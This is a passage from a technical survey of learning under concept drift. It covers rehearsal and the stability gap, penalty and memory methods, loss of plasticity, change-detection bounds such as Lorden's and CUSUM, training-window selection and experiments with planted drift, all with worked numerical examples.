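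Even when the stored labels are right, rehearsal can temporarily worsen performance on old material. At the start of the new period the filter makes no error on A, so the stored messages produce no gradient and the first updates fit only B. With small steps, the score of A falls from 1 to about 0.59 before it climbs back. De Lange, van de Ven and Tuytelaars (2022), in *Continual Evaluation for Lifelong Learning*, call this drop the "stability gap", which they found by testing networks after every update instead of only at the end of each task. In a sequence of 20 image tasks learned with rehearsal, final accuracy averaged 33% across all tasks, but the lowest accuracy on each earlier task averaged only 0.5%. The gap grew when successive tasks were less alike, and it also appeared with weight penalties and other remedies. A model that learns while in service has to make predictions during the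 drop.

### Protecting old weights

Penalty methods need no stored cases. They add a term to the loss that discourages changes to the weights that mattered before:

loss on new cases + (λ/2) · Σ Fᵢ(wᵢ − wᵢ*)²

where wᵢ* is the old value of weight i, Fᵢ measures its importance to the old predictions, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The method has to store two extra numbers for each weight. In the filter both weights mattered equally to A, so F is 1 for both. With λ = 1, the scores are 0.25 for A and −0.25 for B. Both have the right sign, but neither is close to its target, because the penalty holds each weight in place separately and does not allow for a fall in one that offsets a rise in the other. If λ is below 0.5, the filter blocks A, and if λ is above 2, it lets B through.

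A related method, distillation, penalizes changes to the network's old outputs instead of its old weights. Another allows only updates at right angles to earlier ones. Training on A had moved both weights equally, so the filter can now move them only by equal amounts in opposite directions. These updates take the weights to −1 and 2 without ever lowering A's score. But all these methods assume that the old answers are still right. If A becomes spam, this last method forbids the updates needed to correct its score, which stays at 1 however many examples arrive.

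Modular networks give different regimes separate sets of weights. Cossu and colleagues consider them better suited to contradictory data, because one part can learn the new answer without changing the part that holds the old one. But the network may have to grow with each new regime, and it needs a way to select the part that applies.

### Separate memories and stored models

SAM-kNN, a nearest-neighbour method from 2016, keeps recent cases in a short-term memory and older ones in a long-term memory. It predicts from either memory or both combined, whichever has been most accurate lately. For each new case, it finds the nearest short-term cases with the same label and measures the distance to the farthest of them. It then deletes as out of date any long-term neighbours within that distance that have a different label. When the long-term memory fills up, a clustering step replaces the cases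 of each class with half as many representative points, which saves space but loses detail.

The deletion rule assumes that a contradicted case will never be useful again. In *Drift-Aware Multi-Memory Model for Imbalanced Data Streams*, Abolfazli and Ntoutsi (2020) show that it can erase cases that are still valid, especially from rare classes, because the common class supplies most of the new cases that trigger deletions. The learner also needs the deleted cases when a regime recurs. Their method moves contradicted cases to a third store, the working memory, and returns them once they agree with recent cases again, but it has to maintain this store and search it after each new case.

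A library of stored models can hold two contradictory answers because each regime has its own model. Choosing the right model is difficult. Some libraries use statistical tests, while others train a second model to recognise the conditions that suit each stored model. Wu and colleagues built MICE, a library for frozen tabular models that stores sets of labelled rows instead of trained models. After each labelled batch, MICE weights every set by exp(−10 × its loss on that batch). A set whose loss is 0.5 lower than another's gets about 150 times the weight, so the set from an old regime can dominate the prediction again after a single labelled batch. A slower rule blends the result with a prediction from the most recent rows, to limit errors when the library doesn't help.

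MICE keeps at most 12 sets and drops the least recently used one when it needs space. It merges a new stretch of data into an existing set if doing so adds no more than two percentage points to the estimated error. The model runs once for each set and once for each of three windows of recent rows, so a batch can take 15 runs, or 29 when MICE files a new stretch.

A library also depends on each stored set coming from a single regime. When Wu and colleagues shifted the regime changes by 200 rows, the stored sets of 500 rows contained a mixture of regimes. Their accuracy went from 3.1 percentage points above that of a learner that starts afresh after each detected change to 3.7 points below it. Even a set from a single regime is worth storing only if that regime is slow to relearn. In their tests, regimes built from 5 clusters took 50 rows to learn, while those built from 100 clusters took more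 than 1,000. With batches of 100 rows, recalling a 5-cluster regime therefore saves almost no training data.

### When a network can no longer learn

Long training on changing data can also damage a network's ability to learn new regimes. Researchers call this loss of plasticity, and *Barriers for Learning in an Evolving World* (2025) distinguishes it from forgetting, which erases old knowledge but does not in itself block new learning. One test, used in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* (2026), is whether a model that has already trained for a long time can still improve on a new target with a fixed amount of further training. The one-number rule always passes this test, because with η = 0.01 it needs 69 cases to follow a flip, however many flips came before.

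Neural networks can get worse at learning new tasks as they train on more of them. *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2023) reports an experiment in which a network learned a long series of tasks, each requiring it to distinguish two classes of ImageNet photographs. Its accuracy was 89% on an early task and 77% on the 2,000th, about the level of a linear model.

Several mechanisms may contribute, and Liu and Mou (2026) review the main proposals in *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?* Some units go dormant. A common type of unit outputs zero whenever its weighted input is negative. If that happens for every case, its gradient is also zero and training can no longer change its weights. The optimiser, which turns gradients into weight updates, can also carry over state from the previous regime. Adam, a popular optimiser, divides each step by a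 running measure of the size of recent gradients. After a long period of small gradients that measure is tiny, so a sudden, sustained gradient can produce steps more than six times the normal size under Adam's usual settings. Weights may also grow large as the network memorises particular examples.

Another explanation concerns the shape of the loss that gradient descent minimizes. In *Spectral Collapse Drives Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning*, Prakash, He and colleagues found that before a network fails on a new task, the directions of meaningful curvature in its loss disappear, and gradient descent becomes ineffective.

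Remedies for loss of plasticity include resetting the optimiser, pulling the weights back towards their starting values and reviving dormant units. In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, Dohare, Hernandez Garcia and colleagues found that only methods that keep adding random variation maintained plasticity indefinitely. Their method, continual backpropagation, regularly gives a small fraction of the less-used units new random weights. This can conflict with remedies for forgetting, because a unit that is little used now may have been important in an earlier regime.

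Much of this evidence comes from unusually harsh tests, in which every task suddenly assigns new random labels to the same images or shuffles their pixels. When Liu and Mou blended each task gradually into the next, networks lost substantially less plasticity. A network that faces slow drift may therefore keep learning for much longer than the networks in those tests.

The problem also matters to operators who retrain on a schedule, because many save time by starting from the deployed model's weights. Liu and Mou cite earlier work in which networks that started from previously trained weights converged faster but did worse on unseen data. Starting from random weights avoids this, but the new model learns only from its own training data.

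## How soon a change can be detected in theory

A drift detector must record a certain number of model errors before it can distinguish a change from chance. That number depends on the size of the change and on how many false alarms the operator will tolerate. Statisticians study this problem in a field called quickest change detection, which has long been used for quality control in factories.

### Lorden's bound

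In the standard problem, cases arrive one at a time. They follow one probability distribution, f, until some unknown moment, and another, g, from then on. After each case, a rule either waits or raises the alarm. Its quality depends on γ, the average number of cases before a false alarm if nothing ever changes, and on the delay between a real change and the alarm. Lorden's *Procedures for reacting to a change in distribution* (1971) judges a rule by its average delay under the least favourable moment for the change and the least favourable run of cases before it. Pollak's *Optimal Detection of a Change in Distribution* averages over the earlier cases instead of taking the least favourable run.

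Lorden's bound applies to every rule that keeps false alarms at least γ cases apart on average:

delay ≥ (ln γ / D) × (1 + a term that vanishes as γ grows)

D = Σ g(x) · ln( g(x) / f(x) )

D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the new distribution and the old. The ratio g(x)/f(x) measures how much more probable a case is under the new distribution than under the old one, and its logarithm is the evidence the case provides, in nats. D is the average evidence per case after the change. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (Itkin, 2026) gives the intuition that a false-alarm budget of γ requires ln γ nats before stopping, and each case supplies D nats on average.

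If a classifier's error rate rises from 10% to 30%, a mistake becomes three times as probable and contributes ln 3, or 1.10 nats, of evidence for a change. A correct answer becomes 0.7/0.9 times as probable and contributes −0.25. After the change, the average is 0.3 × 1.10 − 0.7 × 0.25, or about 0.154 nats per case. With γ = 10,000, ln γ is 9.2, so the detection delay is 9.2/0.154, or about 60 labelled cases.

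CUSUM, a running sum that restarts from zero whenever it turns negative, attains the bound when it adds up these scores. Before the change, the sum loses an average of 0.116 nats per case, so it stays near zero. Afterwards it gains an average of 0.154 nats per case and reaches a threshold of ln γ in about ln γ / D cases. This threshold limits false alarms to an average of at most one in γ cases, because a sum begins with every case and, in the old regime, each has at most a 1/γ chance of ever reaching ln γ.

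With its default settings, Page-Hinkley needed 260 to 290 cases to detect the same jump. The small default allowance suits a rise of about one percentage point, and the high default threshold makes false alarms much rarer than one in 10,000 cases.

### What the bound gives for a classifier

The ratio ln γ / D is a first approximation to the minimum delay, accurate when γ is very large. *Robust Quickest Change Detection in Multi-Stream Non-Stationary Processes* (Hou, Bidkhori and Banerjee, 2024) reviews the classical theory, in which CUSUM is optimal under Lorden's criterion when its threshold makes the false-alarm rate exactly equal to the permitted rate. The true minimum is therefore the delay of a CUSUM with that threshold. A standard approximation puts this delay well below ln γ / D. All the figures here are for γ = 10,000 and a starting error rate of 10%.

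| New error rate | D, nats per case | ln γ / D, cases | Delay of the tuned CUSUM, cases | Extra mistakes during that delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.154 | 60 | 40 | 8 |
| 15% | 0.0122 | 750 | 310 | 15 |
| 12% | 0.0021 | 4,400 | 1,050 | 21 |

The two delays differ most for small changes. A threshold of ln γ allows for a separate chance of a false alarm at every case, but sums that begin at neighbouring cases share nearly all their evidence. When each case carries only 0.002 nats, 10,000 cases give roughly 20 separate chances, so a threshold of about 3 nats is enough.

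A crude rule shows that 4,400 cases is not the minimum delay. The rule counts the mistakes in successive blocks of 1,000 cases and raises an alarm when a block contains 113 or more. At a 10% error rate, about one block in ten or eleven reaches that threshold, so false alarms are more than 10,000 cases apart on average. At 12%, three blocks in four reach it, and the alarm comes after about 1,300 cases on average if the change falls at the start of a block. Even if the change falls at the worst point in a block, the average delay is less than half of 4,400 cases.

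For small changes, D is close to the square of the rise in the error rate divided by 2p(1 − p), where p is the old error rate. Halving the rise therefore roughly quadruples the number of cases needed for detection in the first approximation, but increases it by less in the tuned CUSUM. Small changes also lead to more extra errors before the alarm (last column), because the larger number of cases outweighs the smaller rise in errors per case.

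D also depends on what the detector monitors. Suppose the rise from 10% to 12% comes entirely from one customer group, which makes up a tenth of all cases and whose error rate has risen from 10% to 30%. A CUSUM that counts only this group's mistakes needs about 25 of its cases, or 250 cases overall, instead of 1,050. An operator who does not know which of ten groups will change can run ten detectors, one per group, each allowed a tenth of the false alarms, and still detect the change after about 400 cases. Hou and colleagues study this kind of problem, where a change affects an unknown subset of many streams.

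### Gradual drift

A slow change provides little evidence at first. If the error rate climbs evenly by s per case, the evidence collected after t cases is approximately

s² · t³ / (6p(1 − p))

If the error rate climbs from 10% to 15% over 5,000 cases, s is 0.00001, and the total evidence reaches 9.2 nats after about 3,700 cases, when the error rate is 13.7%. By the same calculation, an abrupt rise to 15% needs 750 cases. The gradual climb takes longer to detect because the evidence grows with the cube of the number of cases, so the first half of those 3,700 cases supplies only an eighth of it.

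This estimate is also a first approximation, and it is too high. The block rule, with a threshold of 113 mistakes, detects the rise in the error rate after about 2,100 cases on average, when the rate is about 12%.

If the same climb takes 50,000 cases, the formula gives a detection time of 17,000 cases. By then the error rate has reached only 11.7%, but the classifier has made about 146 more mistakes than it would have at 10%, compared with 68 in the faster climb. A detector tuned to sudden jumps does even worse, because it may treat the whole early part of the climb as normal.

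### From cases to days

Suppose the classifier handles 200 cases a day and every label arrives two weeks after the prediction. A γ of 10,000 then means a false alarm about every 50 days. The table uses the tuned CUSUM's delays.

| New error rate | Days to collect the evidence | Days from change to alarm | Extra mistakes by the alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.2 | 14.2 | 570 |
| 15% | 1.5 | 15.5 | 155 |
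| 12% | 5.3 | 19.3 | 77 |

For a large jump, almost all the delay comes from waiting for labels, and a better detector can save only a few hours. A better detector can save days if the change is small or if few cases ever receive a label. If only one case in ten is labeled, collecting enough evidence to detect a rise to 12% takes more than seven weeks. The gradual climb takes 25 days at this traffic. The block rule needs 10.5 days of evidence and 14 days of waiting for labels, so its alarm arrives after 24.5 days, when the climb is almost over.

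Alencar, Cassales and colleagues (2026), in *Concept drift detection in delayed and partially labeled data streams*, measured the effect of delayed labels on an artificial stream with four abrupt changes. A learner that restarted at every ADWIN alarm was right 81.1% of the time with immediate labels and 66.3% with delayed ones. Late labels delay retraining as well as the alarm, so not all of the difference is due to late detection.

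Some operators would find a false alarm every 50 days too many. Huang and Veeravalli (2024), in *High Probability Latency Quickest Change Detection over a Finite Horizon*, point out that a CUSUM with a fixed threshold is certain to raise a false alarm eventually. They let the threshold grow with the logarithm of time, which caps the probability that the detector ever raises one. With a cap of 5% and the growth rate from their simulations, the threshold is 22 nats after 10,000 cases without a change. Detecting a jump to 30% then takes about 140 cases instead of 40, and detecting a rise to 15% takes about 1,750 instead of 310.

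### What inputs cannot reveal

Detectors that need no labels avoid the label delay, but they miss a change in P(Y|X) that leaves P(X) unchanged. For example, a model might predict whether subscribers will renew using only whether they pay monthly or yearly, with half paying each way. At first 90% of yearly payers and 10% of monthly payers renew, so the model predicts renewal only for yearly payers and is wrong 10% of the time. Then the two groups' renewal rates swap. The model is now wrong 90% of the time, but half the subscribers still pay each way, so no rule based on inputs alone could detect the change.

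The swap leaves the probability of every input sequence unchanged, so any rule that uses only inputs raises alarms after the swap at its ordinary false-alarm rate. The model's predictions and confidence scores don't help, because the model computes them from the inputs. In Lorden's bound, D is zero. Anyone with the labels would need about five cases to detect the swap. They would have to match the labels to the inputs, because the overall renewal rate stays at 50% and a count of renewals alone would miss the change.

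Žliobaitė (2010), in *Change with Delayed Labeling*, worked out when a change is detectable before its labels arrive. Alencar and colleagues reproduce the resulting four cases:

| | P(Y\|X) changes | P(Y\|X) stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| P(X) changes | observable | observable |
| P(X) stays the same | unobservable | no drift |

"Observable" here means that a change can be detected from the inputs. The inputs do not show which of the two cells in the top row applies, and only one of those cells involves concept drift. In *Learning from Evolving Feature and Label Streams*, Krempl and Spiliopoulou (2013) summarise Žliobaitė's condition as a requirement that the change in P(X) be related to a change in P(Y|X). They also argue that ordinary semi-supervised learning does not solve the problem, because it combines old labelled cases with new unlabelled ones from a different distribution. In *Learning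 for Delayed Partially Labelled Data Streams*, Gomes (2021) adds that unlabelled data cannot improve a model if P(X) carries no information about P(Y|X).

An operator therefore has to assume how the two are related. *Sequential changepoint detection in classification data under label shift* (2020) assumes that the classes become more or less common while the inputs typical of each class stay the same. For example, suppose 10% of a clinic's patients have an infection, and 80% of infected patients and 10% of the others have a fever. Fever then occurs in 17% of patients. If the infected share rises to 30%, fever occurs in 31%, and the chance that a feverish patient has the infection rises from 47% to 77%. This rise is concept drift for a model that uses fever as its input, and under the paper's assumption the clinic can calculate it from the share of patients with fever, without laboratory results.

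But fever would also occur in 31% of patients if the infection stayed at 10% and some other illness gave a fever to 26% of uninfected patients. The chance that a feverish patient has the infection would then fall to 26%. The inputs are identical in the two situations, so only laboratory results can distinguish them. A model updated on the label-shift assumption would change its predictions in the wrong direction in the second situation.

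### Where the assumptions fail

Lorden's bound assumes that the operator knows both distributions. In practice the operator estimates the old error rate and guesses the new one, and errors in either lengthen the delay or add false alarms. The sum in a CUSUM tuned to a jump from 10% to 30% falls on average whenever the error rate is below 18.6%, so the test treats a lasting rise to 15% as normal. A CUSUM tuned to a rise from 10% to 12% will catch the jump to 30%, but after roughly 80 cases instead of 40. When the size of the change is unknown, tuning to the smallest rise worth acting on is usually safer.

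An error in the old rate is more serious. At a 10% error rate, an estimate from 900 cases has a standard error of one percentage point. If the true rate is 11%, the CUSUM tuned to 12% raises a false alarm about every 2,500 cases instead of every 10,000. For such situations, Mei (2006), in *Sequential change-point detection when unknown parameters are present in the pre-change distribution*, reverses the usual problem by fixing the delay and minimising the frequency of false alarms. Hou and colleagues instead tune the detector to the least favourable pair of distributions. If the old rate could be anything up to 11% and the new one anything from 13% upwards, that pair is 11% and 13%. The guarantee then holds for every combination in these ranges, but detecting a rise to 13% takes about 1,100 cases, compared with about 630 if the operator knew that the old rate was 10%.

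Richer signals make the distributions harder to specify. Itkin studied detectors that read a language model's output one word fragment at a time to detect when it begins to state things its source does not support. Using 33 measurements per fragment, he calculated a lower bound on the delay of 1.3 fragments at γ = 100. The best detector caught under a third of the cases and took 11 to 13 fragments to catch them. Itkin proved that, for large γ, using a wrong score multiplies the delay by D divided by the score's evidence rate, and the rate of his learned score was less than a quarter of D. However, his value of D comes from a simple bell-curve model of the measurements, so part of the gap may arise because the bound is too low.

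The bound also assumes independent cases, although *A Survey on Semi-Supervised Learning for Delayed Partially Labelled Data Streams* (2021) says some dependence can be expected in almost any stream. Suppose cases arrive in groups of five that the model gets right or wrong together, such as five payments by the same customer. A CUSUM tuned to a rise to 12% that treats these cases as independent raises a false alarm about every 800 cases. Raising the threshold until false alarms are again 10,000 cases apart increases the detection delay from 1,050 to about 2,600 cases.

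The theory also assumes a single change, after which the new regime lasts forever. A rise to 12% that ends after 500 cases provides on average about one of the three nats that the tuned CUSUM needs, so it usually goes undetected. If the operator does get an alarm and retrains, the new model's error rate is unknown, and the detector needs several hundred labelled cases to establish a usable baseline. If a second change raises the error rate during that period, the higher rate becomes part of the baseline and the detector doesn't flag it.

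## How much old data to keep, in theory

An alarm prompts an operator to retrain but does not indicate how far back the training data should go. Older cases help a model average out noise, but the model may also learn from them a relation that no longer holds.

### The best window for a drifting mean

Suppose a model estimates a mean that drifts steadily by Δ per observation. Each observation is the current mean plus random noise with variance σ², and the estimate is the average of the latest n observations.

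Averaging reduces the noise variance to σ²/n. But the observations in the window are on average about n/2 cases old, so the estimate lags the current mean by about nΔ/2. The expected squared error is the noise variance plus the squared lag:

error = σ²/n + (nΔ/2)²

A longer window shrinks the noise term and increases the lag term. The total is lowest where its slope, −σ²/n² + nΔ²/2, equals zero, which gives

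n = (2σ²/Δ²)^(1/3)

With σ = 1, the best window is about 27 cases for a drift of 0.01 per case and about 126 cases for a drift of 0.001.

| Window, cases | Squared error, drift 0.01 per case | Squared error, drift 0.001 per case |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.103 | 0.100 |
| 27 | 0.055 | 0.037 |
| 126 | 0.405 | 0.012 |
| 500 | 6.25 | 0.065 |

A 10-case window hardly lags, but noise dominates its estimate at either drift rate. The 126-case window is best for the slow drift, but under the fast one it lags by 0.63 and has seven times the squared error of the 27-case window. Doubling the window from its best length raises the squared error by 67%, while halving it raises the error by 42%, so an operator unsure of the drift rate should err on the short side. Choosing the learning rate of an exponentially fading average involves the same tradeoff between noise and lag.

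Late labels increase the lag, to (n/2 + 100)Δ if every label arrives 100 cases after the prediction. For the fast drift, the best window then shrinks from 27 cases to 10, and the squared error rises from 0.055 to 1.2. The delay alone accounts for 1.0 of that error, which no choice of window can remove.

The formula also assumes that the operator cannot extrapolate. An operator who knew the mean was moving in a straight line could fit a line to the window and remove the lag, but the noise variance would be about four times as large.

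### Choosing a window without knowing the drift rate

The same two errors arise with any learner. Mazzetto and Upfal (2023), in *An Adaptive Algorithm for Learning with Unknown Distribution Drift*, consider a whole family of models and ask how far any model's average loss on the latest r cases can be from its expected loss under current conditions. The gap is at most the sum of a statistical error, which comes from having only r cases, and a drift error, which comes from their age. For classifiers, up to constant factors,

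expected gap ≤ √(ν/r) + rΔ

Here Δ limits how much any model's expected loss can change from one case to the next. The VC dimension ν measures how flexible the model family is. It is the largest number of cases that the family's models can label in every possible way. The best window is about (ν/Δ²)^(1/3) cases, and the resulting error is proportional to (νΔ)^(1/3). Because of the cube root, drift has to be eight times slower to halve the error.

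Earlier methods used this formula to fix the window in advance, so they needed to know Δ. Mazzetto and Upfal's algorithm doesn't. It starts with the latest case and repeatedly considers doubling the window:

1. For every model in the family, compare the average loss on the latest r cases with the average loss on the latest 2r, and take the largest difference.
2. If the difference is at most 4S(r), where S(r) is an upper limit on the statistical error that shrinks roughly as 1/√r, double the window and repeat.
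3. Otherwise stop, and train on the latest r cases.

If the difference is small, doubling the window reduces the statistical error by more than it can add in drift error. A large difference is unlikely to be chance, so the latest 2r cases, and any longer window, must include some cases from substantially different conditions.

In the drifting-mean example, the averages of the latest r and 2r observations differ by rΔ/2. If S(r) is 1/√r and noise is ignored, the algorithm stops at 128 observations for the fast drift and 512 for the slow one. Both windows are more than four times the optimal length, and the root-mean-square error is two to three times the lowest possible. But the algorithm adjusts the window to the drift rate without being given that rate.

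Mazzetto and Upfal prove that, with high probability, their algorithm's error stays within a constant factor of the bound for the best window. They also prove that, in the worst case, no algorithm can beat this bound by more than a constant factor. If nothing drifts, the algorithm's window grows to more than half of the history. The guarantee depends on how far past conditions were from current ones, not on the total movement in between, so a relation that fluctuates around the same state still allows a long window.

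The comparison in step 1 is hard to compute. For classifiers, it requires flipping the labels of the newer half of the 2r cases and finding the classifier that best fits the result. Solving this exactly is infeasible for many families of models, and an approximate solution weakens the guarantee. The formula for S(r) also assumes the worst case. *An Improved Algorithm for Learning Drifting Discrete Distributions* (Mazzetto, 2024) replaces the formula with an estimate from the data, but for the simpler task of estimating how often each value occurs. Its method also doesn't need a fixed list of possible values, which an online shop with changing stock, for example, doesn't have.

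Huang and Wang (2023), in *A Stability Principle for Learning under Non-Stationarity*, avoid the search over all models by training one model on each candidate window. Their method picks the longest window whose model does not have a significantly higher loss than any shorter window's model on that shorter window's data. They tested it on nurse staffing, using records of emergency department visits in New York City. Staffing based on data more than six months old cost twice as much as staffing based on the previous week's data, and their method cut costs by 3% to 64% compared with various benchmarks.

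### Too little new data after an abrupt change

Right after an abrupt change, there may be too little new data to train a model that beats the stale one. Suppose the mean of a quantity with standard deviation σ jumps by J. The old estimate of the mean, based on a long history, now has a squared error of J², and a new estimate from n cases has an expected squared error of σ²/n. The new estimate is better only once n exceeds σ²/J², which is 25 cases for σ = 1 and J = 0.2.

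Žliobaitė and Kuncheva (2010), in *Theoretical Window Size for Classification in the Presence of Sudden Concept Drift*, derive the equivalent for classifiers. A classifier trained on N cases has an error rate of about E + f/N, where E is the rate it would reach with unlimited data and f depends on the type of classifier and the data. The operator should therefore switch to the new classifier after

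N* = f / (error of the old classifier after the change − E)

In the worked example, with five inputs and two overlapping classes, N* is 42. The formulas give error rates of 43.5% for the old classifier after the change, 39.7% for a fully trained new one, and about 47.7% for a new one trained on only 20 cases.

A detector can trigger the switch too early. In the earlier example of a jump in the error rate from 10% to 30%, DDM had stored about 55 cases when it raised its alarm. If the replacement's error rate eventually falls to 10% but f is 20, the switch should come after 100 cases. With 55 cases, the replacement's error rate is about 46%, above the stale model's 30%. *When to Retrain after Drift* (2026) proposes CALIPER, a test of whether there are enough data since a change to retrain.

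Žliobaitė and Kuncheva simulated four policies on six streams and gave the exact time of each change to the policies that needed it. Never updating was the worst policy on every stream. On three of the six, restarting from nothing at each change had a higher error than keeping all data. On congressional voting records with artificial drift, for example, the error was 12.7% for restarting, 12.2% for keeping all data and 11.2% for switching at the estimated N*. Switching at N* had the lowest error on five streams. The exception was a noise-free stream with very different regimes, where the error was 10.0% for an immediate restart and 12.6% for switching at N*.

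The operator can also mix old and new cases. *Selection of Estimation Window in the Presence of Breaks* (Pesaran and Timmermann, 2006) shows that forecasts can improve when the window includes data from before a change. This helps most when the change is small, when few cases have arrived since, or when the data became noisier at the change. In the example with J = 0.2, the old estimate and an estimate from 25 new cases alone both have a squared error of 0.04. A window with those 25 cases and the 25 before them gives 0.03, because halving the noise variance reduces the error more than the added bias increases it. The best share of old cases in the window is σ²/(2J²n), where n is the number of new cases, so it falls from a half at 25 new cases to an eighth at 100.

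With plenty of new data, adding old data helps only if the change was very small. *Adaptive Window Selection for Financial Risk Forecasting* (2026) compares a window of 250 cases from after a change with a window of 500 that adds 250 from before it. The longer window's average is off by half the size of the change. With a standard deviation of 1, the longer window is better only if the change is smaller than about 0.09.

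### Drift rate and the choice of learner

A flexible model needs more data than a simple one, and fast drift limits how much relevant data there is. Suppose a regression with d weights, trained on the latest n cases, has a squared error of dσ²/n + (nΔ/2)², where σ = 1 is the noise level and Δ is the drift per case. A model with one weight misses part of the pattern, which adds 0.1 to its error, while a model with ten weights misses nothing. If each model uses the window that minimizes its error, the simple model's error is 0.16 and the flexible model's is 0.26 at a drift of 0.01 per case. At a drift of 0.001, the flexible model does better, with an error of 0.06 compared with 0.11 for the simple one.

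Zaidi, Webb and colleagues (2018) propose two hypotheses in *On the Inter-relationships among Drift rate, Forgetting rate, Bias/variance profile and Error*. The first is that faster drift favours faster forgetting. The second is that faster forgetting favours learners with low variance, whose results depend little on which cases happen to be in the training data, while slower forgetting favours learners with low bias, which can represent more complicated patterns.

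They tested the hypotheses with three related classifiers. Naive Bayes, the simplest, treats the inputs as independent within each class. A1DE allows each input to depend on one other input, and A2DE on two. The artificial streams had 5,000 cases and 200 yes-or-no inputs, half of which were noise. Every ten cases, the probabilities behind a random half of the inputs shifted by a fixed amount. The table gives the error rate of each classifier with its best window.

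| Shift every ten cases | Naive Bayes | A1DE | A2DE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 (fast) | 25.3% | 33.7% | 36.1% |
| 0.01 (medium) | 5.3% | 4.7% | 8.3% |
| 0.0005 (slow) | 2.9% | 1.56% | 1.51% |

As predicted, the best classifier became more flexible as drift slowed, although A2DE's lead under slow drift was tiny. Replacing the windows with exponential fading gave the same order of winners. Under fast drift, naive Bayes did best with the shortest window tested, 20 cases, and at the medium rate a 50-case window did best.

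Contrary to the hypotheses, A1DE and A2DE did best with slow forgetting under fast drift. Zaidi and colleagues explain that these classifiers could not learn the fast-changing relations with any window, so their accuracy depended on the few relations that never changed, which they learned best with long windows. One forgetting rate for the whole model may therefore be the wrong choice when only some of its inputs drift.

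They also ran the classifiers on four recorded datasets and compared them with 12 standard methods for drifting streams. With the best window length, their classifiers had the lowest error on three of the four. But they had tried many window lengths for their own classifiers and had not tuned the other methods. They had no practical way to choose the window and the classifier as the drift rate changes.

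### When an old regime returns

A window of n cases keeps nothing from a regime that ended more than n cases ago. If the regime returns, the model has to learn it from scratch. A longer window does not solve this. Suppose a mean alternates between +1 and −1 every 1,000 cases. A 27-case window has to refill after every switch, so its average has the wrong sign for the first 13 cases, no matter how many times the mean has switched before. A 2,000-case window always holds 1,000 cases from each regime, so its average is always 0, which is wrong by 1.

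The theory behind these windows does not penalise this loss. Mazzetto and Upfal bound only the error under current conditions, so their analysis does not penalise deleting old cases, even if the regime those cases came from is about to return. Huang and Wang add up errors over time, but their bound grows with the number of separate stretches in the stream, even when later ones repeat earlier ones. A hundred alternations between two regimes therefore count the same as a hundred new regimes. The faster version of their method permanently deletes all cases from before a detected shift.

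Other theoretical work does show a benefit from memory. In the "expert problem", a learner repeatedly chooses among K fixed predictors, and its performance is compared with that of the best sequence of predictors, which changes from time to time. *Equipping Experts/Bandits with Long-term Memory* (Zheng, Luo and colleagues, 2019) improves on the usual guarantees, which treat a switch back to an earlier predictor like a switch to a new one. Over T rounds with S stretches between switches, those guarantees limit the excess loss to at most on the order of √(T(S ln T + S ln K)). The paper's method replaces S ln K with m ln K, where m is the number of different predictors in the sequence. With 100,000 rounds, 100 stretches, 1,000 predictors and only four in use, this lowers the bound by about a fifth. The gain is modest because the learner still has to detect each switch, which accounts for the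 S ln T term.

The gain can be larger when the learner has to estimate each regime from noisy data. Gafni, Iyengar and Zeevi (2026), in *Data Reuse in Non-Stationary Learning*, study a mean that switches S times among M recurring values over T cases. A learner that knows when the switches occur but starts afresh each time accumulates an error on the order of σ√(ST). If it also recognises each value and pools all its past cases, the error is on the order of σ√(MT). With 100,000 cases in 100 equal stretches and four recurring values, the total absolute errors are about 5,000σ and 1,000σ respectively.

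A real learner has to detect the switches itself. It detects them late and misses short stretches, so it stores some cases from one regime with those from another. Each reuse of the contaminated data repeats the bias, and the harm can eventually exceed the benefit of reuse. Gafni and colleagues therefore limit the total influence of each stored block of data, and find that a moderate amount of reuse works best.

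They also prove that any algorithm's accumulated error is, in the worst case, at least on the order of (σ²/g) · S · ln(T/S), where g is the smallest gap between two of the recurring values. In the example, ignoring constant factors, this bound is about 700σ if the smallest gap is σ, which still allows most of the saving from reuse. If the smallest gap is 0.1σ, the bound is about 7,000σ, more than the accumulated error from starting afresh at known switch times.

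## Experiments with planted drift

The theory of detection delays and training windows relies on simplifying assumptions, such as independent cases and a new model that takes over at once. Researchers test detectors and retraining rules without some of these assumptions by planting drift. They generate a stream of cases, or take a recorded one, and change the relation between inputs and target at a chosen case. Because they know when the change happened, they can measure how late an alarm comes and count the alarms that match no change. Unaltered recorded data rarely allow either measurement.

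### Comparing detectors

Researchers first have to decide which alarms count as detections. Iovine and colleagues open a detection window of fixed maximum length at each planted change. The first alarm inside the window is a true detection, later alarms in the same window are not penalized, and an alarm outside every window is false. The window's maximum length affects the score. If the relation changes at case 5,000 and the alarm comes at case 5,600, a 1,000-case window gives a detection with a 600-case delay, while a 500-case window gives a miss and a false alarm.

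The detectors' settings must also be comparable, because any detector can be made faster by accepting more false alarms. *What Changed?* (2026) tested detectors both at their default settings and at settings tuned to give no false alarms on streams without drift. The error-based detectors monitored a logistic classifier, a linear model that turns a weighted sum of the inputs into a probability. DDM and EDDM raised false alarms on unchanged streams at every setting tried. Page-Hinkley avoided false alarms only at a threshold so high that it missed every drift in the streams from SEA, a standard generator. ADWIN missed 60% of the SEA drifts.

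SEA drifts are small, which helps explain the misses. The label depends on whether the sum of two inputs, each between 0 and 10, is below a threshold, and drift moves the threshold. Moving it from 8 to 9 changes the label for only 8.5% of cases.

The tuned error-based detectors also raised alarms on a stream with only input drift. *What Changed?* counts these alarms as wrong advice to retrain, although Hinder and colleagues showed that input drift can make it necessary to fit a new linear regression. The detector proposed in *What Changed?* had no false alarms and no misses, but the test covered only ten random versions of each stream.

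In a much larger comparison, *A comprehensive analysis of concept drift locality in data streams* (November 2023), Aguiar and Cano ran nine detectors on 2,760 benchmark problems grouped by how much of the data the drift affects. They point out that partial drift, such as a change in only one class, is hard to identify accurately.

*Does Better Drift Detection Always Yield Better Models?* (2026) compared three drift detectors, at six sensitivity settings, with an ideal detector that was given the time of the drift and with learners that adapt without alarms. The tests used 500 streams from each of four generators. Each stream had 1,000 cases and one abrupt drift between cases 450 and 550. Detection clearly reduced the error on the Sine streams, and the error on the Agrawal streams was lower when the detector caught the drift. Frequent false alarms raised the error in nearly all combinations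 of model and detector.

### A schedule against two kinds of alarm

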